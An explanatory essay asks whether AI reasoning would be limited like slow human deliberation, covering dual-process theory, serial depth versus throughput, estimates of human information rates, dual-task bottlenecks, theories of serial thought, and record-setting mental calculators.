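# Whether AI reasoning would share the speed limits of human deliberation

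## What is the question, and which kinds of speed are at stake?

People recognise a face or understand a sentence almost at once, but they work through an argument or a long calculation slowly, one step after another. Whether an AI would share this slowness depends on its cause, which could be reasoning itself, the way people organise their reasoning, or the cells that make up the brain.

An adult multiplying 47 by 86 without paper reads the four digits immediately and automatically, but has to work out the answer in steps. One common method is to split both numbers. 40 × 80 is 3,200 and 7 × 80 is 560, which makes 3,760. Then 40 × 6 is 240 and 7 × 6 is 42, which makes 282, and 3,760 plus 282 is 4,042. Each of these seven operations is easy, but it takes seconds to do them in order and to remember 3,760 until 282 is ready. In *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, students in Taiwan had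 up to 50 seconds for each multiplication (a maximum, not a typical time), although one of the two numbers always had a single digit.

Psychologists call the reading of the digits Type 1 processing, which is fast, automatic, largely unconscious and parallel, with many operations running at once. The calculation is Type 2 processing, which is slow, deliberate and sequential. It relies on working memory, the small store that holds the items a person is currently reasoning about. Here those items are the original problem, the 3,760, and some note of which products remain to be calculated. The popular names for the two types are System 1 and System 2. Explicit reasoning, a slightly wider term than Type 2 processing, means reasoning through intermediate steps that the reasoner holds in mind or writes down. The term applies to machines as well as people, without assuming that a machine has anything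 like human working memory.

### Dual-process theory and its critics

The distinction is ancient, but its modern form grew out of experiments on reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and participants must pick the cards that would test the rule that if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other. Only around 10% of people correctly choose A and 7. People typically choose A alone, or A and 3, the two items the rule mentions, and then justify their choice by the logic of the task. On a dual-process reading, a quick process picks the cards and a slower one supplies the reasons.

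As theories of this sort multiplied, the psychologist Keith Stanovich grouped a dozen or so of them in 1999 under the neutral labels System 1 and System 2, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made famous. Stanovich later dropped the labels. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) explains that they suggest the brain contains exactly two systems, which is more than most theorists want to claim.

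In the same paper, Evans and Stanovich define the two types by very few of the dozen or so contrasts listed in earlier tables, such as fast against slow, parallel against serial, unconscious against conscious, and biased against correct. Type 2 processing needs working memory and supports hypothetical thinking, in which a person entertains a supposition without mistaking it for a belief. Type 1 processing runs automatically whenever its trigger appears and makes little demand on working memory. The other contrasts, including speed, are only typical correlates. The definition therefore allows for a machine that deliberates quickly, and the slowness of human deliberation needs a separate explanation.

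Part of their evidence comes from arguments in which logic and belief conflict. In one set of experiments, 71% of participants accepted an invalid argument with a believable conclusion (that some addictive things are not cigarettes), while only 56% accepted a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion. When experimenters add time pressure, or give people something else to remember, logical accuracy falls and belief influences the answers more. The answers shift towards whatever the quick process supplies, whereas one would expect more guessing if the extra burden merely made the task harder.

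Critics raise two objections to the theory. The first is that the listed features do not reliably occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, argue that the division into two types lacks empirical support and is internally incoherent. The forum essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist does not consciously monitor the keystrokes but never starts typing without meaning to, so the activity is both unconscious and intentional. Another example is a puzzle that asks what a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to nearly everyone involuntarily, but only if they are trying to solve the puzzle. Evans and Stanovich can reply that correlated features need not always occur together. That seems right, but the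 division then depends entirely on working memory, and some psychologists hold that the involvement of working memory is itself a matter of degree, as Glöckner and Jekel (2026) note in *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*.

The other objection is that intuition can be logical. Researchers test this by asking for two answers to the same problem, one immediately and one after reflection. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys told people that a group contained 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers and that one member was strong, then asked whether he was more likely to be a technician or a boxer. In one experiment participants had three seconds to give their first answer; in another they also had to memorise a grid pattern while answering. According to Jarrett (2016), in *Contra Kahneman, your mind's fast and intuitive "System One" is capable of logic*,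 people were wrong at first and stayed wrong about half the time. They were right straight away in around 30% of cases, and reflection turned a wrong answer into a right one in only about 10%.

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concludes that no class of answers can be reached only by deliberation. He cites a large study in which limiting deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%, but admits that no deadline, however tight, can prove that people did not deliberate a little. These experiments are also limited as evidence about long calculations, because the boxer puzzle requires noticing one thing, the size of the two groups, rather than working through a series of steps that each depend on the last.

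The newest challenge is to the idea that deliberation is serial. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, had 128 people choose between two stocks on the advice of four experts of known reliability. Half were told to decide spontaneously, and half to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took longer and chose somewhat better, but the researchers found no sign that it had switched to step-by-step rules. For most people in both groups, the best-fitting model was one in which all the evidence interacts in parallel until one option dominates. Glöckner and Jekel then found, in a sample of 249, that the same model fit best for both more and less reflective people. So people who are deliberating are not necessarily reasoning step by step. In the stock task, though, all the evidence stayed on the screen,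 and nobody had to produce an intermediate result and carry it forward, which is almost all that multiplying 47 by 86 in your head involves.

The modest claims that remain are enough for the question about machines. Even De Neys takes it as undisputed that deliberation takes more time and effort than intuition. When people reason through intermediate results, they can keep only a few in mind at once, each step is slow compared with perception, and the steps mostly happen one after another. None of this requires deliberation to be always logical or to happen in one place in the brain. Other experiments point the same way. *Parsing a Cognitive Task* (Sigman and Dehaene, 2005) tested a model in which perception and movement can overlap with a second task, but the central decision stage cannot.

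### Three quantities that "speed" can mean

Nine cooks can serve more dinners in an evening than one, but they can't bake a single cake sooner, because they must mix the batter before baking it and let the cake cool before icing it. The number of dinners per evening is the kitchen's throughput, which is the total work a system completes per second, including everything it does in parallel. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The cake has a serial depth of four: mixing, baking, cooling and icing. A faster oven would get the cake done sooner because it raises serial speed, which is how many steps that depend on one another a system completes per second.

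The multiplication works the same way. It has seven steps, if each product and each sum counts as one, but its serial depth is only three. The four products do not depend on each other, so four people could find them at the same moment. Two people could then do the two intermediate sums, and one person the last. Suppose for illustration that every step takes a second. Someone working alone needs seven seconds, the team needs three, and a team of five hundred still needs three. In general, if a task has W steps in all and a serial depth of D, and the system has throughput R and serial speed S, then the time T obeys

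T ≥ W/R and T ≥ D/S.

More workers or processors help with the first bound but not the second. The claim that a machine "thinks a thousand times faster" is therefore ambiguous, because the thousand could refer to R or to S. A person doing sums in their head works one step at a time, even though some of the work could be done in parallel.

Faster steps are also different from better ones. Someone multiplying 47 by 86 who notices that 47 is 50 − 3 can work out 50 × 86 = 4,300 and 3 × 86 = 258, then subtract. If they can find each product in one step, this takes three steps instead of seven, though no single step is quicker. A quick answer also may not finish the job any sooner. If the 86 is a price that a supplier has to send by post, it hardly matters how long the multiplication takes.

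A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a text. It reads and writes in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so 750 words come to roughly 1,000 tokens. In a standard model, each run of the neural network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. It can also write intermediate text before its answer. To multiply 47 by 86, for instance, it can write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then read those lines back as input when it adds the two numbers. This intermediate text is called the model's chain of thought, and it counts as explicit reasoning because the steps are written out. The model must finish each token before it starts the next, so the rate at which tokens appear in a single answer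 is a measure of serial speed. Throughput is the total number of tokens a data centre produces for all its users in a given time.

### Three claims about the limit

The claim that a machine would be held back as people are could mean any of three things, each of which leads to different expectations.

The generality claim is that any reasoner able to deal with unfamiliar problems needs a slow explicit layer on top of a fast one. Fast responses come from practice or built-in machinery, and a really new problem may trigger none of them. De Neys argues that when people have no intuitive response, they have to deliberate. If the claim is right, every general reasoner, whatever it is made of, will do some tasks at once and have to work others out. Practice will make some of the slow tasks fast, but never all of them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* gives complex arithmetic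 as an example of a task that always stays slow.

That article also describes an AI design called SOFAI, which combines a fast solver that relies on past experience, a slow one that reasons the problem through, and a supervising program that controls when the slow one runs. In a test of finding paths through a grid, the slow solver took about nine times as long as the fast one, and the combination incurred smaller penalties than either did alone. The designers deliberately took the two layers from human psychology, so this is evidence that the division can be useful, but hardly any evidence that a general reasoner must have it. "Slow" here means slow compared with the same system's fast layer, so the generality claim is a prediction about the ratio between the two layers' speeds, not about how many seconds either takes.

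The composition claim is that explicit reasoning is slow because it is built out of the fast layer. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* starts from Kahneman's contrast between 2 + 2, which people know, and 17 × 24, which they have to calculate. A person doing the harder sum might begin with 10 × 24, which brings 240 to mind more or less automatically. Type 2 arithmetic would then be a chain of Type 1 operations, with working memory carrying the result of each to the next. The essay applies the same analysis to ten of Kahneman's examples, from bracing for a starting gun to parking in a narrow space, though only tentatively to one of them (searching memory to identify a surprising sound). It relies on introspection and an inference from Evans and Stanovich's definition, and reports no experiment.

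If the claim is right, an explicit step can never be quicker than the fast operations inside it. A step that runs k fast operations in a row, each lasting t seconds, and then spends h seconds storing and retrieving the result takes kt + h seconds. The formula doesn't fix t at its human value. In a machine with much smaller t and h, explicit reasoning would still be slower than the fast layer, but both could be far quicker than a person's.

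The hardware claim is that the speed of the physical parts limits the speed of reasoning. On this view, people reason slowly because neurons are slow compared with transistors. The claim predicts that a machine will also have a speed limit, set by its own parts. A processor's speed is usually quoted as its clock rate, the number of cycles per second by which it times its circuits. Reasoning speed also depends on how many cycles each step of reasoning takes, which cannot be determined from the clock rate.

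The composition and hardware claims are easy to confuse because both predict quicker reasoning from quicker parts, but they make different predictions when the hardware stays the same. A child who memorizes the multiplication tables acquires new fast responses in much the same brain. The composition claim predicts that the child will now do long sums faster, which the hardware claim alone gives no reason to expect. In *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, Chinese schoolchildren who were quicker at single-step additions were also quicker at additions with several steps. This fits the composition claim, but some children may just be quick at both.

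## Why is deliberate human thought so slow?

Typing a letter or playing a video game has no obvious number of steps, unlike multiplying 47 by 86, which takes seven, so researchers compare such different tasks by measuring information in bits. One bit is what you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, equivalent to choosing among about 1,000 equally likely actions every second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

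### The estimate of 10 bits per second

Their main example is a skilled typist copying a handwritten manuscript at 120 words a minute. That is 2 words a second, and at 5 characters a word it makes 10 keystrokes a second. If every key were equally likely, each keystroke would carry about 5 bits. But English is so predictable that readers can often guess the next letter, and the average character carries only about 1 bit, an estimate that goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The typist's rate is therefore

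2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Typists slow down sharply when they copy random characters, which shows that they rely on this predictability. The calculation ignores the force and exact timing of each keystroke because neither affects the text.

Zheng and Meister collected similar figures from laboratory experiments, games and memory contests:

| Activity | Bits per second |
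|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (record) | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when one of several lamps lights up | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm rapidly between targets | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a deck of cards (record) | 17.7 |
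| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The cube and the cards separate taking in information from acting on it. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. In a record solve, the competitor inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, put on a blindfold and solved it in the remaining 7 or so. Dividing 65 bits by 5.5 seconds gives 11.8 bits per second. If slow fingers were the main limit, inspection should take a much smaller share of the time. A deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ orders, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, or 17.7 bits per second. That time excludes the recall, which came five minutes later.

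The calculation for the senses starts with the cones, the cells in the eye that detect colour and fine detail. Each can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most 100 million bits per second, given a million fibres, 50 spikes a second per fibre and 2 bits a spike. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite a lower estimate of 10 million for the human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. The ratio between input and behaviour could therefore be a hundred million or only one million, depending on where one measures the input.

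Zheng and Meister describe the two ends of this funnel as an "outer" and an "inner" brain. The outer brain handles sensory signals and controls muscles through millions of parallel channels. The inner brain receives the few bits that matter at the moment, combines them with goals and memories, and decides what to do. This division resembles the contrast between Type 1 and Type 2 processing but doesn't match it exactly. Skilled typing, for example, is largely Type 1, yet the choice of what to type still counts towards the 10 bits per second.

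### Objections to the estimate

One objection is that the table itself contains much higher figures, such as 39 bits per second for speech. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, linguists obtained that number by multiplying syllables per second by the average information in a syllable, counting a syllable for less if the one before it made it predictable. Listeners can also predict syllables from the grammar, the topic and everything said so far, and accounting for this would lower the figure. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 bits per second at the level of words, close to what Zheng and Meister get for a recommended narration speed of 160 words a minute. Even if 39 were right, the gap between behaviour and the senses would shrink only by a factor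 of four.

A more serious objection is that the limit does not apply to the body's unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar report a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski make this objection, though they do see such a limit in deliberate thought. They say that unconscious control occupies most neurons in the central nervous system. Keeping your balance on a rocking boat, for example, takes constant small corrections that are not counted. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times (2024) that including such control would give a far higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks convincing. The objection hardly matters here, because this section is about deliberate thought.

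It is less clear that bits of output measure thought. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 plausible moves has produced 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but that doesn't mean the player was thinking a thousand times more slowly than a typist. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, so it doesn't show whether people have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Zheng and Meister try to address this with the game Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked one item out of about a million (2²⁰) in a few seconds, without having to move, which again comes to 10 bits per second or less. But this counts only the item the player chose, not the ones that came to mind and were rejected.

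Ten bits per second is a decent estimate of how fast people make choices that matter to a task, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly they carry out successive mental steps.

### One decision at a time

Serial limits show up more directly when people have to make two decisions in quick succession. Suppose you hear a tone and have to press one of two keys depending on its pitch. A moment later, you see a letter and have to press a different key. *The Brain's Router* describes experiments that vary the gap between the two signals, typically from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. The gap usually makes little difference to the first response, but the second gets slower as the gap shrinks. Psychologists call this slowing the psychological refractory period.

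In the standard explanation, which *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* sets out and Sigman and Dehaene tested, perception and movement can overlap with another task, but the second decision has to wait for the first. Suppose each task takes 100 milliseconds to perceive, 200 to decide and 100 to carry out, so either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If both signals arrive together, the second decision can't start until the first ends at 300 milliseconds, so the second response comes at 600, a delay of 200. If the second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, the delay falls to 150, and if it arrives 200 milliseconds after, there is no delay. In experiments, the delay at the shortest gaps is typically a few hundred milliseconds.

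The explanation also predicts that if the letter is blurred and takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, the second response should be no later when the gap is short, because the extra time falls within the wait. A harder decision about the letter, however, should delay the response by all the extra time the decision takes. *The Brain's Router* tests a simulated network of the cortex against patterns of this kind.

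Psychologists disagree about what causes the wait. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* describes one prominent model in which a structural limit allows only one choice of response at a time, and other accounts in which serial processing is a strategy. Either way, the two decisions in these experiments don't depend on each other, so a machine with two processors could make both at once. Part of human slowness therefore comes from doing steps one at a time when they could be done in parallel, as with the four products in 47 × 86.

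A single decision also takes longer when there are more options. In an experiment by the psychologist William Hick, participants watched two to ten lamps and pressed the key that matched the one that lit up. Their reaction times grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, and later work estimated that people process such choices at about 5 bits per second. At that rate, a choice among eight lamps (3 bits) takes about 0.6 seconds.

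Working memory imposes a separate limit. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) cites the two classic papers on its size. The title of George Miller's 1956 paper gives the number of items as "seven, plus or minus two", and the title of Nelson Cowan's 2001 reconsideration gives it as four. How much a person can hold depends on what counts as one item, because people group familiar material into chunks. Xie and Alanwar note that chess masters remember positions using chunks that novices lack. Similarly, someone who holds 3,760 as a single number has more room for the rest of the multiplication than someone who holds it as four separate digits. When an intermediate result drops out of memory, the person has to work it out again, so limited working memory can make reasoning slower as well as less accurate.

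### Explanations, and whether they apply to machines

Zheng and Meister reject the ideas that the brain has too few neurons for faster thought or that its neurons are too noisy. In monkeys, a single neuron deep in the cortex can distinguish two images as precisely as the whole animal does. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons reproduces many findings about simple decisions, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly steers through the air, navigates by smell and communicates with other flies using fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough neurons for 5,000 flies. Psychologists often say that tasks compete for a limited resource, but in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister complains that nobody has convincingly identified it.

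These arguments count against a shortage of neurons as the cause of slow thought. The speed of each neuron could still matter, because a decision that takes 200 milliseconds might consist of many neural events in a row.

#### Fast operations chained through working memory

Kaj Sotala's essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* argues for the composition claim, attributing much of deliberate thought to repeated use of fast, automatic processes. Drawing on a model by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, Sotala proposes that the brain has rules for choosing which automatic process to trigger next, based on what is in working memory. When someone counts the letter *a* on a page, for example, they keep their attention on the letters, an automatic process recognises each *a*, and a rule adds one to the count.

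A machine that reasoned this way would have to take dependent steps in order, but it wouldn't have to take them at human speed. This account alone doesn't explain why people can't run two chains of reasoning at once, each with its own working memory. Sotala explains that limit with the idea that the brain's many processes can jointly attend to only one mental object at a time.

#### Competition for a global workspace

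That idea comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. *Are we explaining consciousness yet?* (Dennett, 2001) quotes a summary by Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, according to which many specialised networks process information in parallel and unconsciously. A piece of information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it into coherent activity across much of the brain, which lasts long enough for other processes, such as memory and action planning, to use the information. If one piece of information dominates the workspace until another displaces it, deliberate thoughts have to happen one at a time.

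The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts most of this but warns against picturing the workspace as a place where results arrive for inspection. He compares consciousness to fame. Suppose a first-time novelist is about to appear on the cover of *Time* when an earthquake destroys San Francisco, and for a month the world is too occupied with the disaster to notice him. On this view, the limit comes from the competition itself, since only a few contents can have widespread influence at once.

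A machine would share this limit if it had a single workspace, whether its designers built one or it developed during training. A workspace might be worth having because it lets any specialised process use the results of any other. But designers could run many such machines in parallel, and we can't infer how long a machine would need to keep a content active from how long a human brain does.

#### An associative memory that settles on one pattern

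Another explanation is that the cortex works like an associative memory. In a simple artificial version, called a Hopfield network, the connections between units store many patterns. When the network is given part of a pattern, its units keep switching on or off in response to each other's signals until the network settles into one of the stored patterns. It can retrieve only one pattern at a time, because every unit has to take on the state that pattern requires. This could be why people can't follow two contracts at once but can read one with a song in their head, since the song and the contract plausibly use different parts of the cortex.

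It also offers an answer to Zheng and Meister's puzzle about spare neurons. A billion neurons elsewhere in the cortex can't help read a second contract if they haven't been trained for reading. The analogy is loose, though. A single pattern could in principle represent several things together, and musicians at Irish sessions often have to think of the next tune while playing the current one. Engineers can easily avoid the limit in a machine by copying a trained network and letting each copy settle on a different pattern, but copying doesn't shorten a chain in which each retrieval depends on the one before.

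#### Evolution from the control of one body

Zheng and Meister suggest an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems probably guided small sea animals towards food and away from predators. Such an animal was in one place and could make only one movement at a time, so it had no use for following several paths at once. If abstract thinking later took over the same machinery, it would have inherited the restriction to a single path. One hint of this is that memory champions remember long lists by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and placing the items along the way.

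Jiang adds a reason to think the body might also set the tempo. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, but the frequencies of their rhythms stayed similar. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles may be responsible. The basic proteins in muscle are much the same in all mammals, so commands from the brain have to arrive within similar time windows, however large the brain is.

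This account is hard to test, and Zheng and Meister admit that it doesn't explain how present-day neurons enforce the limit. If it is right, it gives no reason to expect the same limit in a machine that never had to steer a body. A robot with one body would still have to choose one movement at a time, but it could first compare thousands of possible movements in parallel. Scientific American quotes Meister as saying that the discrepancy would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel at 10 bits per second each. On his figures, the ratio would fall from a hundred million to a hundred thousand.

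Zheng and Meister also suggest, more tentatively, that the inner brain may need many of its neurons to reroute information quickly. A driver switches every few moments between the road, the mirrors and the speedometer, and each requires a different few bits from the senses. A general-purpose machine would also need some way to do this, though not necessarily a slow one.

#### A serial machine emulated on parallel tissue

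The remaining explanation is that the brain is badly suited to step-by-step reasoning and has to imitate a machine that is good at it. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett describes the conscious mind as a serial virtual machine running on the brain's parallel hardware. A virtual machine is a computer that exists only as a program on another computer. The host computer may have a completely different design, and it often needs many operations to carry out one of the virtual machine's. Dennett thinks people acquire much of this virtual machine from culture, partly by talking to themselves.

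His 2001 paper suggests how parallel competition could produce an orderly sequence without a central controller. Each content that wins changes the chances of those that follow, and successive winners can form a coalition that temporarily steers the competition. A person doing a long multiplication would have to maintain such a coalition until they finished.

In *Ripples and Puddles*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2000) similarly argues that clerical work such as calculation is hard mainly because of the mental activity it has to suppress. He compares calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool, which are visible only when the water below is calm. People recognise written digits with abilities that evolved for identifying berries and mushrooms, and they learn to multiply much as their ancestors learned their village's cooking procedures. Those ancestors also had to stay alert to everything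 around them, but for a clerk adding up figures, the feel of the chair, a noise down the hall and family worries are distractions, and a single missed digit can ruin the result.

A calculating machine has nothing to suppress. Moravec's example is Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator, in which a few cogwheels add numbers better and faster than a person can. Cogwheels turn much more slowly than neurons fire. If Moravec is right about how fast the calculator adds, slow parts can outperform faster ones when their arrangement suits the task, so the hardware claim can't fully explain why deliberate thought is slow.

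Moravec estimates, by extrapolating from the retina, that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion calculations per second. At that rate, a person who spends 20 seconds on 47 × 86 uses the equivalent of 2,000 trillion calculations on a problem with seven conscious steps. Distraction probably doesn't explain all of the slowness, because people in dual-task experiments concentrate on two very simple tasks and the second decision still has to wait for the first. If the emulation argument is right, practice might reduce the overhead, so studying exceptional mental calculators could help test it.

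The argument is strongest for arithmetic, where a machine can do the steps directly and skip the emulation. Moravec does not think all reasoning is like this. People guess the next digit in a long division from a sense of proportion, and they find geometric proofs by seeing symmetries in the figure. A machine that reasoned this way would need depth of its own, and Moravec thought in 2000 that computers were still very shallow. But his figure of 100 trillion measures throughput, so it doesn't show how long such a machine would take for each step.

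## What do prodigies of mental calculation show?

The best mental calculators can multiply two eight-digit numbers in about 16 seconds without notes. There is no sign that their neurons are faster than other people's, so their performance gives some idea of how much practice can speed up deliberate thought.

### Records set under supervision

Stage performers can choose their own problems or learn the answers beforehand, so supervised records are better evidence. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, an online register, gives the rules for multiplication. A computer draws the numbers just before the attempt, and the contestant has to solve ten problems in a row without an error. Contestants may not write down any working, but they can write the digits of each answer in any order. The clock runs throughout, including while they write.

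Aaryan Shukla, an Indian teenager, set most of the records below. The Cuban-born Yusnier Viera specialises in working out which day of the week a date falls on.

| Task | Time | Who, where and when |
|---|---|---|
| Ten products of two eight-digit numbers | 2 min 35.41 s | Shukla, Dubai, December 2024 |
| Adding ten 10-digit numbers, ten times | 78.08 s | Shukla, Paderborn, September 2024 |
| Square roots of ten eight-digit numbers | 71.22 s | Shukla, Lucca, April 2026 |
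| Dividing a 10-digit number by a five-digit one, ten times | 28.81 s | Shukla, Lucca, April 2026 |
| Weekdays of 140 dates | 60 s | Viera, 2018 |

The multiplication time comes from Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*. The register gives 2 minutes 25.4 seconds for the same day, but Diario Panorama's newspaper profile of Shukla, *Tiene 16 años, ganó dos veces el Mundial de Cálculo Mental* (2026), repeats the Guinness figure.

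Older feats are harder to judge. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. Guinness accepted the record but later added that some experts doubted it, largely because it was so far beyond any other supervised performance. According to *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records*, one of the numbers ended in 0, so the problem amounted to multiplying a 13-digit number by a 12-digit one. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, for a total of 156 digit products, or 5.6 per second. In 2006 the record for ten eight-digit multiplications was 13 minutes, or 0.8 digit products per second. Shukla's rate is 4.1, so Devi's no longer looks so far beyond what others have done, though she solved a single problem and he kept up his rate for ten.

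### The speed of each step

Shukla averaged 15.5 seconds per problem. Each problem takes 64 digit products by the schoolbook method, plus 63 additions to combine them, according to World Mental Calculation's *Fastest Possible Processing Speed of the Human Brain*, an article by the competitor Daniel Timms. That makes 127 operations, so the rate is

127 operations / 15.5 s ≈ 8 operations per second.

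Shukla's rate looks much less impressive in bits. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so the 16 digits of a question carry about 53. Shukla took in 53 bits every 15.5 seconds, or 3.4 bits per second. The answer adds no information because the question determines it. This rate is about a third of the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for a typist, which suggests that bits per second leaves out most of the work in a calculation.

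Timms estimates the processing done during the calculation itself. He counts recalling a digit product as 5.64 bits, since it is a choice among about 50 possibilities, and each addition to the running total as 15 bits. A whole problem then takes 1,306 bits of processing, and Shukla's rate comes to 84 bits per second. But this assumes that mental calculators carry out every schoolbook operation separately. If they know larger products by heart, they do less processing than Timms counts.

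If an ordinary adult with pencil and paper did one operation per second, which is only a guess, the problem would take about two minutes, eight times as long as Shukla needs. Without paper, many adults would struggle to finish at all. In *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, 300 people with normal memory spans tried a short running addition with the answer 4,100. Only 70 got it right, and 184 said 5,000.

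Even keen calculators are far behind Shukla. The Mental Calculation World Cup now gives competitors ten minutes to multiply as many pairs of eight-digit numbers as they can, and deducts a point for each wrong answer. In 2024 Shukla got 28 right and scored 25 points, according to World Mental Calculation's *Mental Calculation World Cup 2024* (2024). The median entrant's better round earned 2 points, according to the official scores in *Mental Calculation World Cup*.

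These differences are tiny compared with the gap between people and machines. Moravec (1998) says in *Power and Presence* that a personal computer in 1997 could carry out over 100 million instructions per second. If each of the 127 operations took one instruction, that computer would finish in 1.3 millionths of a second, about 12 million times faster than Shukla. A current processor can multiply numbers of this size with a single instruction, which takes roughly a billionth of a second.

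### How calculators save steps

Most World Cup competitors use some form of criss-cross multiplication, which produces the answer one digit at a time. To multiply 47 by 86, a competitor starts with the units, where 7 × 6 is 42, and so writes 2 and carries 4. For the tens, 4 × 6 is 24 and 7 × 8 is 56, which add up to 84 with the carried 4, so the competitor writes 4 and carries 8. Finally, 4 × 8 is 32, and adding the carried 8 gives 40, so the answer is 4,042.

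The criss-cross method uses the same digit products as the schoolbook method, but the calculator only has to remember one running total, which never exceeds 710 for eight-digit numbers. The schoolbook method produces eight partial results of up to nine digits each, and someone without paper would have to remember them all until the end. The criss-cross method therefore requires much less working memory, though it doesn't make any single multiplication faster.

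Chunking can reduce the number of operations too. Someone who knew the products of all two-digit numbers could multiply two eight-digit numbers as four blocks each, using 16 products instead of 64. They would have to memorise nearly 5,000 products, compared with 45 for single digits. Timms says that the top competitors add in columns of several digits.

In calendar calculation, memory replaces even more of the arithmetic. Timms describes a method that uses three codes from 0 to 6, one for the day and month together, one for the year and one for the century. For 30 June 2019 the codes are 3, 4 and 0. They add up to 7, which leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 7, and 0 means Sunday. Another competitor comments under the article that he has memorised a code for each of the 500 years from 1600 to 2099, which saves him one of the two additions.

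*Table-Based Encodings for Conway's Doomsday Algorithm* (2026) compares memorised tables with the mathematician John Conway's standard method for finding the weekday of a date. The tables only reduce the operations in the two main steps from five to four. But the largest number involved falls from 124 to 6, and the month and year steps no longer depend on each other, which reduces the serial depth. The paper counts operations and does not time anyone, so we don't know how much faster the tables make people.

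Other calculators imagine an abacus. They learn to add by moving beads on a real one, then practise until they can picture the beads and read the total off the image. In an event called flash anzan, competitors use this method to add numbers that flash up on a screen one after another. Timms thinks flash anzan is the fastest kind of mental calculation, and suggests this may be partly because competitors can keep their eyes in one place.

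With enough practice, calculation might become automatic. *Neural Processing Mechanism of Mental Calculation Based on Cerebral Oscillatory Changes* compared novices with abacus experts who had 5 to 27 years of experience. The study did not include the world's best, but it suggests, without testing the idea, that they might be unable to stop themselves calculating when they are only supposed to look at the numbers. If so, their arithmetic would have the main marks of Type 1 processing. This fits Shukla's description, as Diario Panorama quotes him as saying that it goes too fast to think.

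Sometimes an apparent calculation is mostly recitation. Daniel Tammet, a British savant, has divided 13 by 97 in his head to many decimal places. The digits of this fraction repeat every 96 places, and replacing the 13 with another number starts the same cycle at a different point, so a person can memorise the cycle in chunks. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism* describes how Ronald Doerfler, himself a mental calculator, timed Tammet's recitation. Tammet slowed down where a memorised chunk would be expected to end and the next to begin.

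### Brain scans of two experts

Experts can also store intermediate results in long-term memory, in a form they can retrieve almost immediately. Psychologists call this skill long-term working memory. It lets people get around ordinary working memory's limit of a few items, but only for material they have learned to organise.

Some of the evidence comes from a 2001 study of the German mental calculator Rüdiger Gamm. Researchers used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure blood flow in the brains of Gamm and a group of non-experts. They compared activity while people did complex calculations with activity while they recalled arithmetic facts. Gamm used the same areas as the others, but also areas on the right side of the frontal lobe and in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for long-term memory. The researchers concluded that he could switch between holding results in mind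 with effort and storing them efficiently in long-term memory.

Nieder (2025), in *The Calculating Brain*, takes these findings as a sign that prodigies depend more on memory techniques than on innate mathematical ability. This is plausible, but the researchers scanned only one expert, and only after he had become one. His unusual brain activity could result from training, his choice of method, or something about his brain that made the training work so well. PET also averages activity over many seconds, so it can't show how long any single step took.

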